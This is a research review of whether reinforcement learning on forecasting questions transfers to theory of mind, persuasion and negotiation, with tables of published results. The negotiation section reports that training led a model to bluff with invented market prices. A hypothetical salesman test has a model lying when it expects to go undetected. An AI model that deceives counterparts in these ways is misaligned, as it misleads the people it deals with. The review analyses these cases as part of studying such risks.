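*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method than Turtel's earlier work, with no bonus for explanations. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. The table compares this experiment with the four other published ones. Scores are not comparable between rows because the questions and measures differ.

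| Experiment | Starting model | Training questions | Forecasting result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 10,000 from Polymarket and 100,000 generated | Brier score fell from 0.215 to 0.190 |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | 5,120 generated from news | Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179 |
| Chandak and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 52,183 generated from news and 2,000 from Metaculus | Better Brier score than the much larger gpt-oss-120b |
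| Thinking Machines (Mantic) | gpt-oss-120b | About 10,000 generated | Baseline score rose from 38.6 to 45.8 |
| Ye and colleagues, *ALPHABET* | GLM-4.5-Air | 1,028 Polymarket events, most on several dates | Multi-outcome Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 |

Mantic used the baseline score from Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs tournaments for people and AI systems. This score is 0 for answering 50 per cent to every question and 100 for perfect foresight. A forecaster who knew only that 18.8 per cent of similar questions had resolved "yes" in the previous tournament could have scored 22.3 by always answering 18.8 per cent, about half of the trained model's 45.8. Training added seven points, which put the model marginally ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, a leading commercial model at the time. When Mantic trained the same model without its research summaries and its tools for building probability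 distributions, the gain was only three points.

The models still forecast less accurately than the crowd. In the 2025 experiment, Polymarket's prices had a Brier score of 0.151, much better than the trained model's. Twelve newer models tested in *Forecast-Dojo* were also less accurate than the market.

The source of the gain in *Future-as-Label* matters more for transfer than its size, and better calibration probably explains much of it. The starting model's Brier score on 293 Metaculus questions was 0.247, hardly better than the 0.25 from answering 0.5 every time. Its expected calibration error was 0.218, which is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened, after sorting the forecasts into ten bins. Shifting the forecasts in each bin to close the gap would have lowered the Brier score by at least 0.218², or about 0.047. Training lowered it by 0.068.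 This comparison makes the simple correction look better than it would in practice, because the shifts are calculated from the outcomes of the same 293 questions. Still, a model could have made a large part of this improvement without learning anything new about the world or the people in it.

Better calibration can't explain all of the improvement in *ALPHABET*. The share of questions on which the model's favourite outcome was correct rose from 41.6 to 50.5 per cent, and a model that only adjusted its confidence would have kept the same favourites. Ye and colleagues also measured how much of the gain came from better searching. They saved the articles that the starting model and the trained model had found for each question, then had both models forecast from the saved articles without searching. The starting model scored 0.702 with its own articles and 0.686 with the trained model's (lower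 is better), so better articles account for 0.016 of the total improvement of 0.074. The trained model scored 0.628 with its own articles, so better use of the articles accounts for the other 0.058.

GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were not involved in the training, also forecast slightly better from the trained model's articles, so its searches had become more useful in general. Better searching could help with persuasion, but this gain was small, so the effect here would probably have been modest. The larger part of the improvement came from better use of the articles and is harder to interpret. The trained model was ahead by 0.035 even when neither model had any articles, which could reflect better base rates, better calibration or more insight into how people behave.

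In one example from Chandak and colleagues, the model had to predict who would give Harvard a week to produce records about its exchange visitor programme. Before training, it chose Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, because the articles described an earlier ultimatum from her. After 800 training steps, it correctly chose Marco Rubio because it read the question more carefully and used the background's mention of the Secretary of State. On another question, about which country would face a new 25 per cent American tariff, the model was wrong throughout, but its confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.3.

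Their results by subject are more suggestive of social learning. On questions drawn from *The Guardian*, accuracy on world news rose from 21.7 to 33.3 per cent, while accuracy on sport stayed at 43.2 per cent and accuracy on football fell slightly. A model that had learned something about governments would produce this pattern. However, there were only 20 world-news questions, so the gain is about two more correct answers, which careful reading could also explain.

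### How far the improvement carries over to other forecasts

If forecasting RL gives a model a general understanding of events, the model should also improve on kinds of forecasting questions it wasn't trained on, but the evidence that it does is mixed.

Chandak and colleagues trained copies of one model on 20,000 questions each. Training on open-ended questions raised the score on new open-ended questions from −0.009 to 0.086 (higher is better in their version of the Brier score). Training on yes-or-no questions raised it only to 0.004. Training only on open-ended questions also did not improve the model's answers to yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Because the subject matter overlapped considerably, much of what the model learned seems to have been tied to the form of the question.

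Ye and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained GLM-4.5-Air by Chandak and colleagues' method and then let it search for evidence. Its Brier score on their Polymarket events worsened from 0.731 to 0.765, though its accuracy rose by about one percentage point. It used its tools 8.3 times per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model. The method had taught it to reason about evidence that someone else had chosen, and apparently not to look for more. Some of the worsening in the Brier score may be an artefact, because the model gave a probability for only one answer and Ye and colleagues had to spread the remainder evenly over the other outcomes. The trained model did improve on FutureX, a separate collection of forecasting questions.

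The developer who argues that forecasters are a safer kind of AI also found that models trained on prepared summaries of the evidence stopped improving at a level that depended on the length of the summaries. The developer then built an archived version of the web, with old Wikipedia revisions, saved pages and dated news, and let DeepSeek V3.1, a large model with publicly released weights, search it during training. By the developer's account, this model beat much larger commercial models on 100 questions from a Metaculus tournament in spring 2026. No one has independently checked that result, although an earlier version won a few hundred dollars in live competitions.

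Training on Polymarket prices worked less well. A price depends less on luck than a final outcome does, so the models improved quickly on heavily traded questions, but this generalised poorly to other types. The developer suspects that the models learned to find good forecasts online instead of reasoning independently, because people write a great deal about heavily traded questions. If so, the training rewarded research more than judgement. The versions that seemed to generalise best had trained on a wide variety of questions, including the personal ones about regret. That training came closest to rewarding knowledge of individual minds, so a social test of those versions would have been especially informative.

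Other gains did transfer. Ye and colleagues trained a model only on Polymarket events, and its Brier score on FutureX improved from 0.612 to 0.528. The developer's model made good use of ten tool calls after training with as few as three. In both cases, the form of the task stayed largely the same, while the questions or the amount of searching changed.

The failures to transfer within forecasting are a reason to expect little transfer to persuasion, because persuasion differs from forecasting far more than open-ended questions differ from yes-or-no ones. But this evidence is not strong, because a model can learn something about people and still express it badly in an unfamiliar format.

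### Tests outside forecasting

Four of the published experiments tested their models only on forecasts. In 2025, Turtel and colleagues used Polymarket questions and a betting simulation, in which their trained model earned $52 and OpenAI's o1 earned $39. In 2026, they used generated questions and Metaculus questions. Mantic used Metaculus questions and checked how well its model combined with others, and *ALPHABET* used Polymarket events and FutureX. The developer's DeepSeek runs were tested only on Metaculus questions and in the live competitions.

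Chandak and colleagues went further by testing the calibration of their final model, OpenForecaster-8B, on SimpleQA, which asks for short facts, and on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which test reasoning across academic subjects. Calibration improved on all three. An appendix compares the model's accuracy on general benchmarks before and after training. None of these benchmarks tests theory of mind, persuasion or deception, but the team released the model, so other researchers can run such tests.

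They also checked whether the model's forecasts of events up to 2028 were consistent with one another. For instance, the probability that something happens and the probability that it doesn't should add up to one. The main text reports improvements of 44 and 19 per cent on two measures of consistency, while the table in the appendix gives 15 and 4 per cent. In that table, violations of the adding-up-to-one check rose by 46 and 37 per cent. So the benefits of training were uneven even within probability judgements.

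The calibration result is the only evidence from these six experiments that forecasting RL changes how a model behaves on other tasks. It is weak evidence about social ability because calibration transfers unusually easily. If a model is overconfident about everything, a general habit of stating lower probabilities will improve its calibration in chemistry, history and politics at once, but no comparable habit would let it work out what a particular listener believes.

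A better-calibrated model does not necessarily make better choices. Suppose a model is deciding which of three arguments to use on a voter, and estimates their chances of success at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. After reinforcement learning on forecasting questions, it might lower these estimates to 0.6, 0.55 and 0.5. The new estimates could be far more accurate, but the model would still pick the first argument and persuade as many voters as before. To persuade more, it would have to rank the arguments differently, which requires knowledge about voters or arguments that it would not gain by becoming less confident in general.

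Calibration can matter when a model is deciding whether to take a risk. Suppose a model plays a salesman in a test where a lie is worth telling only if it has at least a 75 per cent chance of going unnoticed. An overconfident model estimates the chance at 90 per cent when it is really 60, so it lies and often gets caught. A better-calibrated model would tell the truth. It would lie less often without being any more averse to lying, and the lies it did tell might succeed more often because it would choose safer occasions. Better calibration could therefore lower a deception score that counts lies, but raise one that measures how often lies succeed.

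The most direct effect on honesty would be fewer confident mistakes. Chandak and colleagues suggest that a developer could substitute "I do not know" for any answer to which the model assigns a probability below 0.1. That would make a chatbot less misleading, but it requires a rule outside the model. The calibration tests also asked for a probability with every answer, so they do not show how confident the model sounds in ordinary conversation. In one training example, while reasoning about an Australian weather forecast, the model considered how to maximise its Brier score and concluded that it should be honest about its confidence. This fits the earlier doubt about how far such honesty would spread.

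## What other training experiments show about transfer to social skills

No published forecasting experiment has tested social skills, so the nearest evidence comes from training on other tasks. Researchers have trained models on theory-of-mind questions, negotiation, and puzzles with no people in them, then tested them on tasks they had not been trained on. If training on one set of theory-of-mind questions barely improves a model's answers to another set, we should expect training on forecasting questions to improve them even less.

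### Training on theory-of-mind questions

Three teams trained the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about seven billion weights, and came to different conclusions. All three used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers in a required format.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, trained a model on 3,200 questions from the Hi-ToM and ExploreToM data sets. In a Hi-ToM story, five characters enter a room, move an object such as a tangerine between containers, and leave one at a time. A first-order question asks where Oliver thinks the tangerine is. A fourth-order question asks where Oliver thinks Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks it is. Training raised the model's accuracy on Hi-ToM from 52.2 to 83.3 per cent. Accuracy also rose on material left out of training, from 28.8 to 82.8 per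 cent on fourth-order questions and from 54.7 to 74.0 per cent on ToMi, an older set of stories.

None of this helped with mathematics. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 92.0 to 91.6 per cent. It had little room to improve, but the smallest model trained had plenty, and its score also fell, from 48.0 to 45.5 per cent.

Lu and colleagues doubted that high scores on these tests required tracking anyone's beliefs. Their model with 1.5 billion weights nearly doubled its accuracy on Hi-ToM while its responses became 88 per cent shorter, with hardly any reasoning left in them. Models that simply learned to imitate the correct answers did about as well as the ones trained with RL. The larger models did keep writing out their reasoning, and some of it was useful to others. GPT-4o-mini answered 30.5 per cent of fourth-order questions correctly by itself, and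 77.3 per cent after reading the reasoning of a trained seven-billion-weight model with the conclusion removed. (The reasoning may have explained the characters' beliefs, or it may have passed on a trick.)

In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) used tests that looked less like the training data. They trained seven copies of the model, one on each combination of the Hi-ToM, ExploreToM and FANToM datasets. The copy trained only on FANToM, a set of conversations that characters join and leave, improved from 27.0 to 91.5 per cent on two-choice questions about false beliefs. When asked to list the characters who knew a fact or could answer a question, it scored 40.9 per cent, slightly below the untrained model's 43.0. On OpenToM, a set of longer stories that no copy had trained on, the seven copies scored between 56.9 and 61.8 per cent, compared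 with 59.2 for the untrained model.

The untrained model scored 43.0 per cent on the list questions when prompted to reason step by step, and 29.6 per cent without that prompt. The best trained copy scored 45.9 per cent. That is a gain of about 16 points over the score with the plain prompt, but about 3 points over the score with the step-by-step prompt, which is the better comparison.

The Hi-ToM results are the clearest sign that training improved something other than theory of mind. The untrained model's score fell as the questions became more complicated, from 65.8 per cent on first-order questions to 34.2 per cent on fourth-order ones. After training on the first three orders, the model scored 73.3 per cent on first-order questions and 94.2 per cent on fourth-order questions, which it had never seen. A model that worked through the characters' beliefs one by one should do worst on the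 fourth-order questions.

The structure of the stories suggests an explanation. In a simple story, where nobody comes back or talks to anyone after leaving, the answer to a nested question is the object's location when the first of the people named in the question left the room. For example, Oliver can't think that Chloe knows about a move that happened after either of them had left. A fourth-order question names four of the five characters, so if the names are chosen at random, the first character to leave is among them 80 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a first-order question. A model that ignored the names and always gave the object's location at the first departure would therefore do well on fourth-order questions and badly on first-order ones. A copy that Sarangi and Salam trained only on fourth-order questions scored 85.8 per cent on those and 35.0 on first-order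 questions, which is roughly what this shortcut would produce.

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, looked for such shortcuts systematically. They asked a language model to propose rules that might give the right answers without any reasoning about minds, then tested those rules. They also checked whether superficial features, such as the length of an answer, predicted whether it was correct. Four of eight popular data sets failed, namely Hi-ToM, ExploreToM, FANToM and ToMi. For Hi-ToM, a single rule about where the object was when a particular character left gave the right answer 95 per cent of the time. The two earlier teams had therefore done all their training on data with shortcuts, and the unfamiliar stories on which Lu's model improved had shortcuts too.

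They then trained the model on OpenToM, which had passed the audit. The table shows each team's results with the same seven-billion-parameter model on data sets it hadn't trained on.

| Experiment | Trained on | Tested on | Did the test pass the audit? | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Hi-ToM and ExploreToM | ToMi | No | 54.7 | 74.0 |
| Sarangi and Salam | ExploreToM | Hi-ToM | No | 44.4 | 37.1 |
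| Sarangi and Salam | Hi-ToM, ExploreToM and FANToM | OpenToM | Yes | 59.2 | 59.4 |
| Zhong and colleagues | ExploreToM | Hi-ToM | No | 43.6 | 35.3 |
| Zhong and colleagues | OpenToM | ExploreToM | No | 62.0 | 71.0 |
| Zhong and colleagues | OpenToM | ToMATO | Yes | 67.5 | 70.4 |

The teams' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. Two teams trained on ExploreToM and tested on Hi-ToM, and accuracy fell in both cases, by 7 and 8 points. The large gain on ToMi probably reflects its similarity to Hi-ToM, since both sets were generated by scripts in which characters move objects and leave rooms. The choice of training data explains most of the remaining difference. Training on data with shortcuts did not improve results on OpenToM, while training on OpenToM led to some improvement on other tests.

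That improvement was modest. The 9-point gain was on ExploreToM, which had failed the audit, so it is hard to interpret. ToMATO is a better test because it uses conversations and asks about intentions, desires and emotions as well as beliefs. Training on OpenToM raised accuracy on ToMATO by 2.9 points, about an eighth of the gain from training on ToMATO itself, which brought accuracy to 90.0 per cent. A better prompt might improve the untrained model's accuracy by as much.

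Gains transferred better within a data set. A copy trained only on OpenToM's first-order questions improved from 45.7 to 74.3 per cent on OpenToM's second-order questions. The RL-trained model also learned more than which words go with which answers. When Zhong and colleagues changed a detail in each OpenToM story to reverse the right answer, for instance from "like" to "dislike", that model lost 8 points, compared with 17 for a model trained by imitation.

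### Training on negotiation

Answering questions about a story is quite different from dealing with someone whose goals differ from yours. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research trained copies of a small model, with about four billion weights, to negotiate, using a method they call SocialRL. Each copy trained in one of six settings, and its reward depended only on how good the final agreement was for the side it represented.

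In Deal-or-No-Deal, two players divide books, hats and balls, which they value differently. In CaSiNo, two campers divide food, water and firewood. Craigslist and Marketplace are both about the price of a purchase. In Job Interview, a worker and a recruiter settle five terms of employment, and in Calendar, an assistant arranges a meeting at a time that suits its user. The team then tested every copy in all six settings. The table gives the untrained model's scores, from 0 to 100, followed by the change after each kind of training. The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows each copy's change in the setting where it had practised.

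| Trained on | Deal-or-No-Deal | CaSiNo | Craigslist | Job Interview | Calendar | Marketplace | Average change in the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (score) | 58.3 | 47.6 | 31.8 | 47.9 | 30.1 | 17.4 | – |
| Deal-or-No-Deal | +7.3 | +1.5 | −3.6 | +0.2 | +6.9 | −2.4 | +0.5 |
| CaSiNo | +1.4 | +2.7 | −0.9 | −1.6 | +3.0 | −0.6 | +0.3 |
| Craigslist | −1.9 | +1.8 | +26.5 | −3.2 | −3.5 | +31.7 | +5.0 |
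| Job Interview | +2.7 | +3.5 | +1.0 | +11.5 | +7.2 | −1.3 | +2.6 |
| Calendar | +2.4 | −0.2 | −15.1 | −16.8 | +23.9 | −0.2 | −6.0 |
| Marketplace | −2.5 | −1.2 | +18.4 | −10.8 | −3.3 | +66.4 | +0.1 |

Training in one setting led to large gains in another only between Craigslist and Marketplace, the two settings about price. The gains went both ways, probably because the model learned to bid low and keep quiet about its limit, which works in any price negotiation but doesn't help with choosing a meeting time. The untrained Craigslist buyer opened below its own target price in 3 per cent of games, and the trained one did so in 78 per cent. In Marketplace, the untrained buyer revealed its budget or the most it would pay in 62 per cent of its opening messages, and the trained buyer almost never did.

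Most of the larger gain also seems to have come before any reinforcement learning. The Craigslist copy first learned by imitating example negotiations, because the untrained model so rarely opened with a low bid that RL had nothing to reinforce. A copy trained only by imitation scored 44.4 in Marketplace, compared with 17.4 for the untrained model and 49.1 after RL.

The paper's summary says that some isolated games "transfer nothing", without naming them. The averages suggest that these are Marketplace, CaSiNo and Deal-or-No-Deal. Marketplace's average is near zero even though training on it raised the Craigslist score by 18.4 points and lowered the Job Interview score by 10.8. Excluding the two gains between the price settings, the other 28 changes average −1.3 points. Many of the 28 are too small to distinguish from noise, but there is no sign that practice in one setting improves a general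 negotiating skill.

The training taught the model to bluff. After the imitation stage, the Craigslist buyer mentioned prices elsewhere on the market in 29.6 per cent of its messages, up from 3.7 per cent. The game didn't supply these prices, so the model had made some of them up. The reward depended on the final price, so an invented comparison received the same reward as an honest argument that led to the same price. Forecasting RL lacks this incentive because the model has no negotiating partner to deceive.

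### Predicting the other side's next move

Hua and colleagues also asked which part of theory of mind matters in a negotiation. They measured preference inference (working out what the other side wants) and next-action prediction (working out how the other side will respond to a planned move). The untrained model got about 62 per cent of the preference questions and 54 per cent of the next-action questions right.

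In four of the six settings, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 produced example negotiations in which it stated what the other side wanted, made its move and predicted the response. The small model then learned to imitate these examples, with no reinforcement learning. Its next-action accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points, and its preference accuracy reached between 63 and 71 per cent, depending on the setting. Its average negotiation score rose from 45.4 to 54.6, while copies that imitated only the moves reached 50.0. Merely prompting the untrained model to write out the same steps lowered its score to 35.3. Trained copies that were better at predicting the next action also negotiated better, but preference accuracy had little relationship with negotiation results.

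This finding is directly relevant to forecasting RL, which rewards a model for predicting what people will do but not for inferring what they want. If prediction is the part of theory of mind that wins negotiations, then forecasting RL trains that part.

This inference has several problems. The finding is a correlation of unreported strength. The copies learned both to predict and to bargain like GPT-5.2 from the same examples, so training on those examples may have improved both skills without either causing the other. Preference accuracy also changed much less than next-action accuracy, so it had less chance to correlate with anything.

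The model also had to predict the effects of its own actions, such as how the sewould react if it offered $150, which is an intervention in Pearl's sense. A forecaster who predicts whether a company will sell a subsidiary by June is not predicting how the company would respond to the forecaster's own offer. A better test would train one copy of the model only to predict the other side's moves, train another on something unrelated, and compare how well they negotiate. Ni and colleagues' Diplomacy experiment was loosely similar, but much of the improvement probably came from learning the rules.

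### Training on problems without people

Some kinds of training do carry over widely. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) built *Reasoning Gym*, a library of more than 100 types of puzzle that a program can generate and mark. They trained copies of a model with about three billion weights, each on one category of puzzle, and tested them on others. Training on algorithmic puzzles raised accuracy in algebra from 23.8 to 52.9 per cent and in geometry from 0.8 to 23.2 per cent. Training on logic raised accuracy on graph problems from 19.8 to 28.9 per cent. There were also small losses. For example, training on algebra lowered the score on a set of abstract grid puzzles from 6.5 to 4.2 per cent.

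Some of these gains may come from better formatting of answers. The training also rewarded correct formatting, which the models learned quickly, and a model that starts below 1 per cent in geometry may be able to solve more problems than its score suggests. The size of the gain also depends on the model. After training on generated mathematics puzzles, a Qwen model improved from 48.5 to 58.2 per cent on the MATH benchmark, while a Llama model of similar size went from 45.1 to 46.2. The two models had learned from different text beforehand, and the puzzles may have brought out abilities that only the Qwen model already had.

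*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) examines how far such training transfers beyond mathematics. *Reasoning Gym* has no social test among its main results, and its "cognition" category consists of visual patterns written out as text. Its results mainly support the idea that forecasting RL could improve social skills by improving general reasoning.

Two papers offer some evidence on whether better general reasoning helps with theory of mind. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compares reasoning models, which are trained extensively to solve problems step by step, with their ordinary counterparts. On theory-of-mind tasks, the reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, generally did no better, and limiting the length of their reasoning improved their scores. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) is more positive, and proposes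 that RL makes a model's existing theory of mind more robust without adding new ways of reasoning. Both could be right, because a model that handles unusual versions of a question better may have no advantage on the ordinary version. But both papers compare finished models, whose training can differ in many ways, so they provide weaker evidence than an experiment that changes only one thing.

*MARO* (2026) reports transfer in the opposite direction, from social training to other skills. Training models through interaction in simulated societies typically raised their scores in mathematics and instruction-following by 2.5 to 3.3 percentage points. Training on theory-of-mind questions, by contrast, did not improve GSM8K scores, perhaps because a quiz demands less planning than a long interaction. We can't infer from MARO that training on mathematics or forecasting would improve social skills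 by a similar amount, since transfer is often one-sided. In SocialRL, for example, Job Interview training raised the Calendar score by 7.2 points, but Calendar training lowered the Job Interview score by 16.8.

### What to expect from forecasting RL

These results suggest that forecasting RL would produce at most a few points of specific transfer on a theory-of-mind test without shortcuts. Direct practice on theory-of-mind questions added between 0 and 3 points on the two clean tests in the table, and forecasting questions resemble those tests less than the practice questions do. The total gain could be larger, because forecasting RL might also improve general reasoning, as training on puzzles did in *Reasoning Gym*.

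Forecasting RL will most likely change persuasion and negotiation skills little, though a loss is quite possible. Calendar training made the model a worse negotiator in two other settings, even though all three involve bargaining with someone, and forecasting RL could likewise reduce a model's conversational skill. An experiment should therefore test for both gains and losses. If forecasting RL does teach a model something socially useful, the improvement should appear first on tasks that resemble forecasting, such as predicting whether a listener will accept an offer, and only later, if at all, in the offers the model makes.

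Training on forecasting questions may transfer more than training on stories generated by a script, because news is much more varied. Knowing who left the room first won't help a model forecast a court ruling, so it may have to learn something more general. But forecasting also has shortcuts, especially base rates.

The experiments with controlled training also used small models, with at most about seven billion weights, while the forecasting experiments included the far larger gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V3.1. Size seems to affect what a model learns. In Lu's experiments, the models with three billion weights or fewer drastically shortened their reasoning, but the larger ones did not. A much larger model might learn more general lessons from forecasting, or it might gain less because it already knows most of what forecasting could teach it about people.

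Similarity between two subjects is a poor predictor of how much training on one will improve the other. Training on algorithmic puzzles raised geometry scores by 22 points, while training on one set of theory-of-mind questions raised scores on another set by 3. Forecasting and persuasion both involve people, but that alone is weak evidence that practice at one will help with the other.

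## Whether better forecasters are better at reading minds

Comparing existing forecasters takes much less work than training new ones. If the models and people who forecast best also understood others best, both skills might depend on one ability, which forecasting RL might strengthen. If the two rankings were unrelated, that would be some evidence that a model or person can be good at one skill without being good at the other.

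### A game with recorded motives

The most direct comparison of models comes from *CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations settle land, develop technologies, trade and fight. The game's own software plays every civilisation and stores the numbers that control how each one behaves, such as how aggressive it is. A researcher can therefore check a model's guess about a civilisation's character against those numbers, which isn't possible for a real prime minister.

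The benchmark has 1,900 decision points taken from 475 games. At each one, a language model reads three snapshots of the game, usually 40 turns apart, and a summary of what happened in between. It then attempts three kinds of task.

The first is forecasting, in which the model predicts eleven quantities, such as a civilisation's treasury or number of cities, 60 to 300 turns ahead. It also gives probabilities for events, such as a city being captured or an alliance forming.

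The second is to work out what the snapshots don't show. The model ranks the civilisations by aggression, expansion, trade and love of building, and infers three rules of that particular world, such as how often disasters happen.

The third is predicting the effect of an intervention. The researchers edit a saved game, for instance by destroying a city or making one civilisation more aggressive, then continue both the edited game and an unedited copy. They tell the model what they changed, and it predicts how the two games will differ. Some edits are placebos that should have little effect, such as raising a trait by 3 points when the real edit raises it by 90.

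The table gives the results when models could see the whole map. The forecasting score is for forecasts of quantities, where 0 matches extending the recent trend and 1 is perfect. The effect-size score is 0 for predicting that an edit changes nothing and negative for worse predictions. General capability is a model's score on the Intelligence Index, which the company Artificial Analysis compiles from many other tests.

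| Model | General capability | Forecasting | Traits: pairs in the right order (%) | Rules: correct (%) | Direction of effect: correct (%) | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 45 | 0.37 | 50 | 44 | 57 | −0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 44 | 0.34 | 50 | 43 | 61 | −0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 45 | 0.33 | 54 | 48 | 65 | −0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 0.27 | 56 | 50 | 63 | −0.60 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 40 | 0.26 | 52 | 45 | 60 | −0.57 |
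| Qwen3.8-27B | 34 | 0.25 | 52 | 34 | 61 | −0.34 |
| Inkling | 26 | 0.22 | 53 | 47 | 54 | −0.31 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15 | 0.21 | 52 | 47 | 64 | −0.61 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 40 | 0.19 | 53 | 50 | 64 | −0.58 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 23 | 0.08 | 52 | 47 | 43 | −0.63 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12 | 0.03 | 50 | 43 | 57 | −0.65 |
| *Simple baseline* | – | 0 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 0 |
| *Estimated ceiling* | – | 0.68 | 59 | 93 | 71 | 0.39 |

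Models that forecast better did not consistently do better on the other tasks. GLM-5.3 forecast best but ordered the civilisations' traits no better than chance. Sol came fourth in forecasting and first on traits. Gemma, one of the least capable models overall, predicted the direction of effects almost as well as Opus.

Every model predicted the size of effects less accurately than a forecast of no effect would have. The models overreacted, and most changed their forecasts about as much for a placebo edit as for a real one. Opus scored best and changed its forecasts least, so a high score here may reflect steadiness more than causal insight.

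The trait results are the closest to theory of mind and also the weakest. Li and colleagues built a statistical model that used 33 measures of each civilisation's behaviour, including information hidden from the language models, and it put only 59 per cent of pairs in the right order. Chance is 50 per cent, so the useful range is only 50 to 59, and small errors can change the ranking. Sol and Opus also answered only a tenth of the questions, to save money.

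A program with fixed settings, not a person, controls each civilisation, and the researchers had to alter the game because several traits had little or no effect on behaviour. The trait task tests whether a model can identify settings such as a program's aggression, not whether it can tell what a civilisation believes or whether that belief is mistaken. A model could fail this task and still understand people quite well, because its training text contains far more about them than about Freeciv's software.

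### Forecasters as advisers

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues tested whether the models gave useful advice. One fixed model played the game and revised its plans, either alone or with advice from another model. Advice from Sol improved the player's score by 1.40 points compared with revising alone, and advice from Opus improved it by 1.28. Advice from Kimi K3 lowered it by 0.66, although Kimi had the highest forecasting score of the four advisers.

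In one game, the player treated a possible defeat as certain. Opus corrected this and told the player to spend its remaining gold on a single fortified defender, which saved two cities. Extending trends would not have been enough to produce that advice, because it required judging what the enemy would do and what a defence would change. With only four advisers, the pattern may be luck, and the results are consistent with no link between test scores and useful advice.

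One experiment also changed a model's forecasting without changing the model itself. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next wrote itself notes after studying three other games, and with these notes its forecasting score rose by 0.09. Its effect-size score rose by 0.24 for real edits and 0.25 for placebos. The notes made it less erratic in general but no better at telling edits that matter from edits that don't. This is closer to a transfer experiment than any ranking of models is, though the notes changed what the model could read, not its weights.

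### Why a correlation across models can mislead

Models that are better at one task tend to be better at most others. They may have more weights, more training text or more training on reasoning, and any of these could improve both forecasting and mind-reading. The two skills would then correlate across models even if training one never affected the other.

A simple example shows how strong this effect can be. Let G be a model's general capability, a its particular talent for forecasting, and b its particular talent for reading minds. Suppose the three are unrelated and each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores for forecasting (F) and mind-reading (M) are

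F = 0.8G + 0.6a and M = 0.8G + 0.6b.

F and M have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so good forecasters will mostly be good mind-readers too. But if forecasting RL raises only a, F goes up and M doesn't change. We therefore can't infer the effect of training from the correlation across models.

A partial correlation helps by asking a narrower question: do models that forecast better than their general capability would suggest also read minds better than it would suggest? Writing r for the correlation between two scores, the formula is

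(r_FM − r_FG × r_MG) / √((1 − r_FG²)(1 − r_MG²)).

In the example this is (0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8) / 0.36 = 0, which is the right answer.

It is right only because G is known exactly. Real indexes of capability are imperfect. If the available index had a correlation of 0.9 with G, its correlation with F and with M would be 0.72, and the partial correlation would be about 0.25. A researcher could mistake that for a real link between the two skills, when it came only from the imperfect measure of general capability.

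The same calculation can be done for the eleven models in CivWorldBench. The table below uses rank correlations calculated from the published scores. Forecasting and general capability have a correlation of 0.84.

| Score compared with forecasting | Correlation with forecasting | Correlation with general capability | Partial correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traits | −0.05 | 0.07 | −0.20 | −0.74 to 0.49 |
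| Rules | −0.10 | 0.15 | −0.42 | −0.83 to 0.28 |
| Direction of effect | 0.27 | 0.34 | −0.03 | −0.65 to 0.61 |
| Size of effect | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.31 | −0.40 to 0.79 |

In the last row, models that forecast well were also much better at predicting the size of effects, but most of that correlation disappears after adjusting for general capability. The same adjustment removes little from the correlation in the first row, because trait scores were almost unrelated to general capability.

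The intervals are too wide to support any conclusion. After Fisher's transformation, which is used to compute such intervals, the standard error with n models and one control variable is 1/√(n − 4), or 0.38 for eleven models. The interval in the trait row includes both a fairly strong positive correlation and a strong negative one. Narrowing it to about 0.2 either side of zero would take about 100 models that are reasonably independent of each other, which two models from the same developer are not.

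The finding that forecasting and trait-reading are unrelated also depends on two models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Without them, the correlation changes from −0.05 to 0.75. However, excluding models after seeing their scores is not a valid way to test a claim. Both models were also near chance on traits in the benchmark's other two settings, so their results were not a fluke of one set of questions.

General capability also complicates Li and colleagues' claim that their benchmark measures something specific to forecasting. They combine all the tasks into one index, which has correlations of 0.79 to 0.95 with leaderboards for forecasting real events, on panels of four to six models, and 0.76 with general capability. But it is more relevant to compare how well the index and general capability each predict the leaderboards. On three of the four panels, general capability does slightly better than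 the index, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. On the fourth it does much worse, but only three models had the scores needed for that comparison. In these small panels, then, a model's general capability is usually enough to predict how well it forecasts real events.

The size of the confound also depends on the theory-of-mind test. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on 192 versions of the false-belief story. In half of the versions, the main character sees someone move the object and so has a true belief about where it is. Larger models did better on the false-belief versions and worse on the true-belief ones.

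The word "thinks" seems to be part of the reason. People often say that someone "thinks" something when that person is wrong, and the models had apparently learned to associate the word with false beliefs. A benchmark of only false-belief stories would therefore make larger models seem better at reading minds. If larger models also forecast better, forecasting and benchmark scores would correlate, partly because of a bias that causes errors whenever the character is right.

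### Traders and market forecasters

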